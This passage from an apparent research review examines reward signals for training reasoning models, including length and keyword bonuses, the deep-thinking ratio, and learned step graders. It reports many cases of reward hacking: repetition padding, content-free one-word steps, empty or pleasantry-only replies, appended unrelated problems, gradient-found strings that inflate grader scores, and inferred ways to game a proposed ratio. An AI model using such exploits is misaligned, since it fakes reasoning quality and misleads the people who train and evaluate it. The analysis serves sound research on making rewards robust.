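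The formula may explain why the correct ranking didn't help. When the model's attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, it can learn only from the bonus, as with step scores under GRPO, and here the bonus only teaches it to write more. Even with no bonus added to the reward, accuracy fell when the team trained only on questions whose right answers were longer, on average, than the wrong ones.

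Solutions can grow uncontrollably even under a plain outcome reward. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from two models trained to imitate long solutions. Both models' solutions grew until they reached the 16,000-token window, and accuracy then dropped. The team replaced the outcome reward with a "cosine reward", which scores correct solutions higher when they are shorter. It also penalizes wrong solutions less when they are longer, because the team wanted the model to think for longer when it was likely to fail.

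This steadied the length and improved benchmark results, but with enough training the model exploited the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its solutions to hard questions. The repetition was worst when training accuracy was low, as one would expect if the model earns the length bonus only on wrong answers. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the team had treated as a sign that it was trying another approach. A penalty for repeated word sequences made solutions shorter and raised accuracy.

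### Rewards for reflective words

In Chen, Min and colleagues' experiment, only the action reward lengthened solutions without the same loss of accuracy. The team attributed this to rewarding reasoning actions instead of length. The cap of 20 words, meant to stop the model from producing only the keywords, may also have helped.

But a model can write the keyword without checking anything, so the padded lamp solution would get the bonus for its empty "Wait, let me check that". An accuracy curve can't show whether the additional "waits" in a trained model introduce real checks or empty ones.

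Models can also improve without using more words that suggest reflection. When Yeo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on outcomes alone, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, while its use of "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" barely changed.

Later designs limit or replace the keyword count. *REA-RL* (2025), which also rewards brevity, lowers a solution's reward if its density of reflective words is in the lowest fifth, but gives nothing extra for more such words above that threshold. In *OPERA* (2026), a step that contains a reflective word earns a bonus only if it also makes a reference answer more probable, and the total bonus levels off as such steps accumulate. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) replaces the count with a judge that scores the reflection itself, first of all on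 whether it assesses the previous step correctly.

### A length reward that seemed to work

In an apparent counterexample, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics without stored answers. A solution scored 1 if software could parse its format as proper mathematics, plus a length reward that rose to 1 at half the maximum length and fell to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted solution could score at most zero.

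A 7-billion-parameter model that began at 36.6%, averaged over three benchmarks, reached 56.8% this way. Training on correct answers took it to 53.0%.

Most of the gain has little to do with length, since the format reward alone brought the model to 51.6%. Xin and colleagues interpret the whole result as drawing out ability the model already had. The lead over the outcome reward is fragile, and more than half of it comes from two extra questions on AIME 2024. When the team replaced the curve with straight lines that still rose and fell, the average was 51.0%, slightly below format alone, though moving the peak of the original curve gave between 55.4% and 57.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the outcome reward scored higher, at 38.7% to 35.7%.

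The downward half of the curve was essential. Without it, solutions quickly approached the limit and were cut off, as in Chen, Min and colleagues' runs. So a target length can be a tolerable proxy when it is close to the length of a normal solution and the model mainly needs to learn tidy habits. These results don't show whether the steps were sound.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Length may be a poor measure of how much a model thinks. As an alternative, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens that the model settles on only in its last layers.

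A language model passes each position in the text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same conversion to any earlier layer's output gives roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

1. For token $t$ and each layer $l$, convert the layer's output into a distribution $p_{t,l}$ over next tokens.
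2. Measure how far it is from the final layer's distribution $p_{t,L}$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.
3. Find the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. The token settles there.
4. Call the token deep if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers. In a 36-layer model, this means layer 31 or later.
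5. Divide the number of deep tokens by the number of all tokens in the solution.

In one worked example, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while the number after an equals sign settled late. When the model repeated that number soon afterward, the number settled earlier than it had the first time.

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio by sampling 25 answers per question from eight model variants on four hard benchmarks. For each of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, they sorted the answers into five bins and correlated the bins' average accuracy with the ratio and, separately, with length. The mean correlation was 0.683 for the ratio and −0.594 for length.

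That contrast slightly overstates the ratio's advantage, because a correlation of −0.594 is also informative, and preferring shorter answers turns it into +0.594. Correlations over five averaged bins are also much larger than correlations over single answers would be. A better test is whether the ratio can pick out good answers to the same question. With 48 answers per problem on AIME 2025, a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios was right 94.7% of the time, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the tokens. Oddly, the ratio worked as well on the first 50 tokens as on complete solutions. Fifty tokens are barely enough to restate the problem, so the ratio may partly reflect how a solution starts rather than how much work goes into it.

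Small changes to the definition of settling can greatly change the correlation. In one test, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 cut it from 0.962 to 0.012. In another, switching to a different standard distance measure changed it from strongly positive to −0.698. The baseline also varies between models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), which defines settling somewhat differently, found that 33% of tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers in one model and 85% in another.

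All of this evidence comes from models that were not rewarded for raising the ratio. Chen, Peng and colleagues used it only to select answers, and no published experiment seems to have trained a model on it. A measure can predict accuracy well and still fail as a reward, as length did in the runs above.

The ratio's definition suggests some easy ways for this reward to fail, though these are inferences. The ratio has all tokens in its denominator, so a model could raise it by dropping shallow ones. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 170 of them deep, cutting 200 articles, connectives and other shallow tokens would raise the ratio from 17% to 21%. For one model that Chen, Peng and colleagues plotted, the ratio ranged only from about 13.5% in the worst bin to 18% in the best. The model could also insert arithmetic on irrelevant numbers, since results of calculations settle late. And because a repeated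 number settles early, the reward might discourage the model from recalculating a result to check it.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. At higher settings it was more accurate but had a lower ratio, possibly because it spread its computation over more tokens. Rewarding a higher ratio could therefore push such a model towards its behaviour at the low setting.

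### Bonuses only for right answers

A more common defence is to keep the crude measure but give the bonus only when the answer is right. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison. Their method, DIVER, rewards variety, not depth. One version of the bonus measures how little a solution's wording overlaps with the other solutions in its group, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in none of the others. The researchers derive the bonus from potential-based shaping, but it adds up to the finished solution's diversity, so the usual guarantee does not seem to apply.

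They tried giving this bonus to all solutions, only to wrong ones, and only to right ones. In the first two cases, solutions grew much longer and test accuracy fell sharply, because a long, rambling solution has more room to differ from the others. Adding a length penalty to the first version controlled the length but left accuracy poor, because a wrong answer could still gain reward by being unusual.

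Only the version limited to right answers worked. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% to 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, depending on the measure of variety, compared with 40.7% for a strong version of GRPO. A separate language model ranked solutions on logical consistency and three other qualities, and put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. This is some evidence of better reasoning, although presentation can also affect such rankings.

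*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for length penalties. Adding a length term to the task reward consistently hurt task performance, while multiplying the two did not. With multiplication, an answer with a task reward of zero gets a total reward of zero at any length.

### Rewards for making the right answer more likely

A gate decides which solutions can earn a bonus. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also replaced the crude measure with one that asks what each step contributes. Their method, SWAP, cuts a solution into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk $k$ it computes $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer at that point. The chunk's reward is

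$$\Delta_k = \max\!\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big),$$

so a chunk earns something only if it makes the correct answer more likely than it has been at any earlier point, including before the solution began.

Suppose the probability of a one-token answer starts at 5%, rises to 30%, falls to 10%, recovers to 30% and ends at 90%. The first rise adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the reward. The fall and recovery add nothing, and the last rise adds ln 3, or 1.10. The total is 2.89, which is the highest log-probability reached minus the starting one. This holds for any path, so a model can't increase its reward by lowering the probability and raising it again, or by adding filler.

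SWAP also penalizes solutions longer than the median correct solution to the same question, and puts most of that penalty on the chunks that contributed least. It applies the step rewards and penalties only to solutions with correct answers.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the step rewards alone lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks from 42.3% to 40.9%. Combining them with the outcome reward gave 45.7%, and the full method, SWAP, gave 46.5% with solutions less than half as long as the original model's. The outcome reward's contribution to accuracy is clearer on a 14-billion-parameter model, where plain GRPO reached 77.4% and SWAP 77.6%. There, SWAP mainly shortened the solutions, to 4,324 tokens each instead of 6,975.

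Li and colleagues also checked whether the score identifies steps that matter. In 570 correct solutions, they deleted a chunk and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when the chunk had a high score, 5.5 when it was chosen at random and 1.3 when it had a low score. This is causal evidence, which token and keyword counts lack. But it concerns whether a step helps the model reach the answer, and a false step can do that too. A model that already suspects the right answer could also earn the full total by writing it down at once, and the length penalty would favour doing so.

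### Paying for less depth

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, applied a gated reward to a speech model that reasons mostly without words. Before it answers, the model runs through a series of latent steps, which are internal vectors that it feeds back into itself. Their number is a more literal measure of depth than the length of a text. With $q$ for the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, and $L$ for the number of latent steps, up to 64, the reward is

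$$R = q\left[1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{L-1}{63}\right)\right],$$

minus small penalties for failing to stop properly. A perfect answer earns 1.5 after one latent step and 1 after 64, and a worthless answer earns nothing at any depth.

Added depth by itself therefore always lowers the reward, and it can raise the reward only by improving the answers. Going from 12 latent steps to 15 lowers the reward for a right answer from 1.413 to 1.389. That is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right from 60% to a little over 61%.

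When Wang and colleagues removed the bonus for brevity, the model used 19.5% more latent steps. The extra steps brought no clear benefit, as the model's score rose by 0.18 points on one benchmark and fell by 0.80 on another. These results come from single training runs, and differences of that size could be chance. The model trained with the bonus still used more steps on harder questions. On science questions, it used 15.07 steps for the hardest group and 13.27 for the easiest group with enough examples. This shows that a model can adjust its depth to a question's difficulty even when the reward discourages depth overall.

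### Padding on right answers

Giving the bonus only for right answers removes the incentive to ramble on questions the model can't solve, but on questions it can solve, the model can still raise its reward by increasing whatever the bonus measures. When Yeo and colleagues changed their cosine reward so that longer right answers scored higher than shorter ones, length increased explosively. DIVER's bonus could in principle be exploited in a similar way, since adding irrelevant formulas that no other solution contains would raise the bonus for a right answer. Hu and colleagues cap the bonus and shrink it during training, which limits the gain without removing it.

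SWAP, AURAL and the original cosine reward discourage padding by penalizing extra length in correct answers. However, in Li and colleagues' experiments, increasing the weight on the step term shortened solutions further but lowered accuracy, especially on the hardest problems.

Even at the best setting, none of these rewards tests whether a step is true. The lucky lamp solution, which adds vans to crates, passes the gate and has no padding to remove, and its false first line makes the answer 48 more likely. Penalizing that line requires a grader that judges its content.

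## Experiments in which learned step graders were gamed

A learned grader can score a step on its content, but reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to write whatever the grader overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens with three openly available graders. They edited existing solutions, searched for strings that raise the scores, and then trained a model on the scores.

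Two of the graders, from the developer Skywork, have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and estimate how likely a solution is to succeed. Tiwari and colleagues used these graders' score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. The third grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, has 7 billion parameters and is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score as the reward.

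### Rewording a solution and breaking it

For the editing test, GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts marked where each solution first goes wrong. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the reasoning false or separated the solution from its question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7-billion-parameter graders.

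| Edit | Qwen's grader | Skywork's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on the scores from either Skywork's or Qwen's grader, but the two missed different kinds of broken reasoning. One edit inserted "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a remainder calculation. Insertions like this lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 with Skywork's grader. That is partly defensible for a grader that estimates likely success, since an unused assumption doesn't make the right answer less likely. Skywork's results on changed numbers are harder to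 defend, because its average drop for these edits was only about half of Qwen's. In one such edit, the question's 3-mile walk became 8 miles while the solution went on using 3.

Qwen's grader did well on both of these edits, yet its scores fell by only 0.07 when the question was removed. The results for swapped questions are unclear. Tiwari and colleagues say Skywork's grader penalizes most swaps heavily while Qwen's hardly changes its scores, but their averages show a slightly larger penalty from Qwen's.

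The good results on wording also depend on the choice of edits. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted extra steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones. This raised the score from Qwen's grader by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Skywork's grader was less sensitive to extra steps (11.8%) but more sensitive to reordering independent steps (30.2%). Adding words like "clearly" had less effect on both graders.

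Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams combined step scores. Shihab and colleagues analysed the average, and adding lines to a solution can raise its average step score but not its minimum. Their threshold for inflation is also relative, so a solution whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as inflated.

### Strings that raise the score

Tiwari and colleagues next took flawed solutions to AIME problems and searched for a single string of tokens that would raise all their scores. The search used the grader's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score.

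On the small Skywork grader, a 100-token string raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average for eight solutions to the following year's problems, which the search had not used, from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". On the larger Skywork grader, the best string raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35.

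The search failed on Qwen's grader. The eight solutions averaged 0.66 with nothing added and 0.44 with the best 100-token string. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of the lowest step score, because text that raises one step's score tends to lower another's. But a search that ends below its starting point gives little evidence of whether the grader has a weakness.

A policy in training has no access to the grader's gradients and starts from ordinary text, so it may never produce anything like these strings. But the strings show how much a score can change without any change in the reasoning.

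### Training on the grader alone

For the training test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the grader's score as the only reward.

The small Skywork grader's score is supposed to be the probability that a solution will succeed. The average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

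With Qwen's grader, which had resisted the string search, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A grader that looks for errors has none to penalize in that sentence, much as with the "Thank you." that Cheng and colleagues' models produced.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect grader would have had few right answers to reward. A model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, and GRPO can only reinforce solutions the model already sometimes writes. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with an outcome reward for comparison. But as training went on, both graders increasingly gave high scores to wrong solutions, which a perfect grader would not have done.

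### How much of the gain was style

A rising score with flat accuracy could still reflect some improvement in reasoning, such as better first steps in solutions that later go wrong. To separate reasoning from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the Skywork-trained model's solutions to AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. If the reward came from better reasoning, rephrasing should not change it.

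The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained model's averaged 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained model's solutions fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%,$$

which they attribute to style. They call the remaining 0.226, or 57%, the content component.

The calculation lacks a control. Rephrasing might slightly lower any solution's score, and the paper doesn't report rephrasing the untrained model's solutions to check. In the editing test, rephrasing lowered scores by 0.02 on average with Skywork's larger grader. If it had the same effect here, style's share would be 0.149/0.395, or 38%, so the missing control probably makes little difference. A rephrasing model can also drop or correct a step, which would shift the result in either direction.

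Rephrasing lowered the score by 0.02 in the editing test and by 0.169 in the test after training. The editing test replaced one ordinary wording with another, whereas training may have pushed the wording towards whatever this grader overrates, so that a paraphrase moved it back. If so, a grader can pass the editing test and still reward style heavily once a model trains on it. However, the two results come from Skywork graders of different sizes, and the small one may simply be more sensitive to wording.

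Is the other 57% better reasoning? Rephrasing preserves a good deal besides reasoning, including the number of steps, the density of formulas and a firm conclusion at the end. The last of these matters here because the last step's score was the whole reward. A model that had learned to finish every failed derivation with a definite result would keep that gain after rephrasing. Then again, a small model might set up more problems correctly and still fail to finish them, and accuracy wouldn't register the change. Settling the question would take a count of wrong steps before and after training, by someone other than the grader, and Tiwari and colleagues don't give one. Given the accuracy, I'd be surprised

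 if much of it were better reasoning, and 43% looks more like a lower bound on the share due to gaming.

### One-word steps

Adding an outcome reward does not by itself prevent gaming. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition-style problems with both outcome and step rewards. A right answer earned 5, and each step earned the grader's score, up to 1. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO.

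As training went on, the steps became shorter and more numerous. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model began with "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers.", which scored 0.97. Some later steps were only an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing". The total reward for this solution was 146.42. The solution had more than 140 steps, since a step can earn at most 1 and a right answer adds 5.

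The grader's errors explain only part of the gaming. It gave the emoji 0.20 and "nothing" 0.13, which are low scores, but when step scores are summed, any positive score raises the total. The high scores for the empty headings were errors, and they may come from how Gao and colleagues labelled the grader's training data. A larger model tried eight times to finish the solution from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that does nothing can easily be labelled correct this way, because the larger model can still solve the problem from there.

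| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% |
| Outcome + summed step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Outcome + normalized step scores, after 2 passes | 29.7% |
| Outcome + normalized step scores, after 5 passes | 12.4% |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.3% |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.7% |
| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

With summed step scores, the model ended up less accurate than before training. With normalized scores, a team that stopped after two passes would have found the step grader almost harmless, so short experiments can miss the damage.

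Clip and Delta, the two rules described earlier, prevented the collapse. The grader then added only 0.9 percentage points over the outcome reward alone. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the outcome reward on nearly every measure of accuracy, so the benefit is probably real. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the steps had become sounder.

### How the formula determines the exploit

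The model in that experiment padded its solutions because the reward formula was a sum. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried several formulas with the same type of grader, and each led to a different exploit. Their 14-billion-parameter grader writes an explanation for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on these judgments, without using stored answers.

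The simplest reward was 1 if the grader's final verdict was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". The model learned to attempt the question and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. One question asked how many minutes a walk takes, and the right answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, which is the walker's original speed, a correct intermediate result. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the grader gave the whole response 1.0. With graders that judged each step, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same collapse happened at about step 400 with a version of the grader that gave only a final verdict.

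This formula did not tie the verdict to the question. Rahman and colleagues fixed that by rewarding a response only if it contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

They then added credit for individual steps. If the grader marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct and $y$ is its final verdict, the reward is

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

The model began splitting simple operations into many steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, reaching the right answer both times. The later version opens with "we need to understand the problem and the notation used". If the grader marks one step wrong in each version, the fraction $k/n$ rises from 18/19 to 38/39, and the reward from 0.979 to 0.990. GRPO's rescaling magnifies this small gain when every solution in a group gets a "yes".

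Another formula, Selective Advantage, was meant to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions. It updated the tokens of a step only if the grader's mark for the step agreed with the result for the solution, so a failed solution lost reward only on steps marked incorrect. Solutions again grew longer throughout training. The grader marked few errors in long solutions, so long solutions that failed lost almost no reward.

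The model did the opposite, putting its entire solution inside one step, when Rahman and colleagues used a formula from earlier work. The formula gives each step $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution, then subtracts the average over all steps of all solutions in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

For example, suppose a group has two solutions, one with a single step and one with ten, and the grader marks every step correct. The single step gets 1 and each of the ten gets 0.1. The average over the eleven steps is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the rescaled values are +3.16 for the single step and −0.32 for each of the ten. Each step's credit is its own value plus the values of the steps after it, so the first of the ten gets −3.16. Training therefore penalizes the ten correct steps, though it would reward the same text written as a single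 step.

With the format rule in place, the model trained with the simple yes-or-no reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching stored answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The gap was about the same when the team averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. So training with a learned grader can produce higher accuracy than training with a check of the final answer. But the grader was twice the size of the policy and learned from the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed down from stronger models. The comparison also doesn't show whether the steps behind the right answers improved.

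### Why graders misjudge steps

Changing the formula can't help when the grader gives a high score to a false step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution requires that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No numbers satisfy these conditions, but the grader scored the step 0.973.

They attribute such errors to bias in the training labels. If the people or programs that label steps tend to approve of certain phrases, lengths or layouts, a grader trained on those labels learns to reward these features whether or not the step is correct. To look for these features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and selected those that differed most on wrong steps with high scores. They then recalculated each score as an average over the values those features usually take, so that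 their presence in a particular step no longer affected its score.

The correction lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and left normal steps almost unchanged. When a fixed model used the corrected scores to choose its next steps, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. These results only partly support the explanation. Taking 0.04 off a score of 0.973 still leaves the impossible step with a very high score, so the identified features can account for only some of the error. Nobody trained a policy on the corrected scores, and a policy might learn to exploit them in other ways.

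A grader may also become unreliable because the text it reads differs from its training text. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, had Qwen's grader choose among five candidates for each step of a solution. This helped models that write ordinary mathematical solutions, such as Mathstral, which rose from 40% to 54.6% on MATH-500. It mostly hurt models that write long chains of thought with doubts and rechecks. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 74% to 72.8% on the same test and from 34% to 29.8% on another.

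The one large exception is a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which went from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad problems. Dontsov and colleagues don't explain this increase. The 41.5% score may be an error, because the model solved only 32% of the problems at least once in four unguided attempts.

Inside the grader, they found 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models. Forty responded to spacing, punctuation and special characters, and ten to mathematical content or the structure of an argument. They conclude that the grader judges this text by its surface. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they selected the features for telling two kinds of text apart, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. They also didn't switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. A simpler test gives better evidence. A linear model could predict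 much of the grader's score for reasoning text from the grader's second layer, but for ordinary solutions such predictions worked only from about the middle of the network onwards. A score that is largely predictable from the second layer probably doesn't depend on much checking of the mathematics.

Unlike these graders, the one trained by Lightman and colleagues still worked well on 224 questions from exams newer than its training data. Only the questions were new, however, and the same kind of model wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, each update moves the policy's text further from the text the grader was trained on and towards text that the grader scores highly, so a grader that is accurate at the start of training can be useless by the end.

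### Small models and missing outcome rewards

Most of these failures occurred under conditions that make gaming easy. The policies had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Tiwari and colleagues trained on one year's AIME problems, and their string search used eight solutions. Neither they nor Rahman and colleagues included an outcome reward in the runs that collapsed, so a wrong answer did not lower the model's reward as long as the grader scored its steps highly.

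Adding an outcome reward probably reduces gaming. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, giving the final answer a tenth of the total weight reduced the number of catastrophic errors and nearly halved a measure of abnormal solution length, from 6.49 to 3.49. An outcome reward would also have reduced the incentive to give one-sentence replies to AIME problems, though only for a model that could sometimes solve them. But Gao and colleagues made a right answer worth five perfect steps, and their model still increased its reward by writing 140 more steps.

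Larger models could game a learned grader either more or less than small ones. A stronger policy can earn more reward without exploiting the grader, but it is also better at finding what a fixed grader overrates. DeepSeek, which trained R1 at a far larger scale, decided against learned graders for its reasoning problems partly because of reward hacking. The experiments with small models can't show how often large ones would find the same exploits, but several take very little skill. Any model can split a step in two, merge ten steps into one or write a sentence with no content, so the reward formula or the grader has to keep these changes from raising the reward.

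## Step rewards designed to resist gaming

Designers of step rewards have tried to prevent these failures by limiting the total reward a solution can get from its steps, by rewarding steps only when the answer is right, or by using the grader only to choose which solutions the model trains on. With each approach, at least one team has trained a model that was more accurate than one trained on answers alone. Fewer teams checked whether the steps had become more correct, and none of those discussed here tested whether the trained model's answers depended on its steps.

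### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When researchers use a step grader to choose among finished solutions, they typically rank each solution by its lowest step score, but in reinforcement learning they add the scores up. This mismatch led Cheng and colleagues to propose the minimum rule described earlier. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well.

They illustrate the problem with a solution from one of their runs. Asked to rotate a complex number around a point, the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, and made its first mistake in the fifth step. The grader gave the planning steps 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and most of the later steps negative scores. Under summation, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps therefore got +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credit, including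 a correct one that had scored 0.90. Training on this solution makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt the problem. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan, since the first three scores add up to 2.71 and all nine to 2.54.

With a softened version of the worst-step rule, every step of the same solution gets negative credit, and the first mistake gets the most negative, −0.32. The model still has an incentive to stop early, because the lowest score is 0.75 for the plan alone and −0.70 for the full attempt. But it can learn this only after it has tried stopping at the plan, whereas summing the scores reinforces planning in every ordinary failed attempt. This may be why worst-step scoring delayed gaming but didn't prevent it.

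Cheng and colleagues trained their grader on the step labels OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used that grader to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition-style problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included an answer check on some of the problems. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With worst-step scoring, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

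The next table gives average accuracy on those benchmarks with worst-step scoring. In the last column, the model also received an outcome reward, but only on the 10% of problems for which the team supplied answers.

| Model | Before training | Step grader only | Outcome reward only | Step grader + 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
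| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

A step grader with no access to answers roughly matched the outcome reward. On one benchmark, runs with the grader reached the outcome reward's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The overall saving is smaller because the method needs a grader trained on human labels and has to run it on every solution.

The 53.3% beats the outcome reward by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 questions, where the model got 33 right instead of 24. The 3.8-point gain on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that the combination helps, because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks. Each figure comes from the best version saved during a run, so the figures for the grader alone presumably come from before gaming began.

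Models still gamed the reward whenever it came entirely from the grader. At step 270 of one run, the grader's score was rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, and models in such runs ended up replying "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the grader reading from left to right, which means its score for an opening pleasantry can't reflect the lack of a solution after it. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, worst-step scoring with a different grader led to one-sentence replies within 100 training steps.

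Supplying answers to a tenth of the problems kept the model from learning to give empty replies. An empty reply earns no outcome reward on those problems, and the model presumably can't tell them from the rest, so it doesn't learn the habit on the others either.

Even this combination collapsed when the team doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to appear among those the answer checker marked correct. The step scores did not penalize them either, and by step 365 accuracy was dropping sharply. Counting such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned kinds of repetition the detector missed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the grader overlooked the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

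The PURE experiments measured only accuracy. They show that a step reward can be made stable enough to compete with an outcome reward, but they don't show whether it made the steps more correct or the answers more dependent on them.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code runs

A stricter safeguard is to withhold the step reward from every solution that fails. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming, where a test suite can judge each answer. Their method, also known as Posterior-GRPO, gives a solution the reward

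$$R = F + O + O \cdot P,$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right format, $O$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests, and $P$ is a grader's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. A well-formatted solution earns 1 if its program fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes, so good-looking reasoning can't make up for a broken program.

A larger model wrote reasoning for many coding problems, then produced improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a logical gap. The grader trained on pairs of versions and learned to score the better one higher.

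A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way averaged 58.5% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with the outcome and format rewards alone and 50.4% before training. Its largest gain was on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, from 58.5% to 68.3%, and it did not improve on the hard ones.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from judging the reasoning well. Fan and colleagues built a test of 219 hand-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, and their grader chose the better one in 62.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 99.8% on a public set of mathematical comparisons, so it may handle some kinds of difference far better than others. They illustrate the improvement with a problem about perfect squares, in which the model trained without the reasoning reward left out negative numbers, but across the benchmarks they measured only accuracy.

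Fan and colleagues describe the gate as enforcing consistency between the reasoning and the program, but it checks only that the program works. A model could write a polished plan, ignore it, write a correct program some other way and earn the full 3 points. They knew that a program might not follow the stated plan, and when they built their test, they had GPT-4o discard every case in which it didn't. The training reward includes no such check, though a reward for faithfulness would need something close to it.

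The gate also means that the grader's scores alone determine what the model learns from questions it always gets right. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model learns nothing from these questions under plain GRPO, but GRPO's rescaling also makes flaws in the grader most influential on them.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes PAPO, a related method for mathematics that also uses step scores only to compare right answers with one another. In the same setup, rewarding only the step grader's score led to gaming and collapse, and multiplying that score by the outcome reward brought only marginal and inconsistent gains. Multiplication is a gate, since a wrong answer gets no reward, so gating can keep training from collapsing without making the step scores useful.

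### Using the grader to choose training samples

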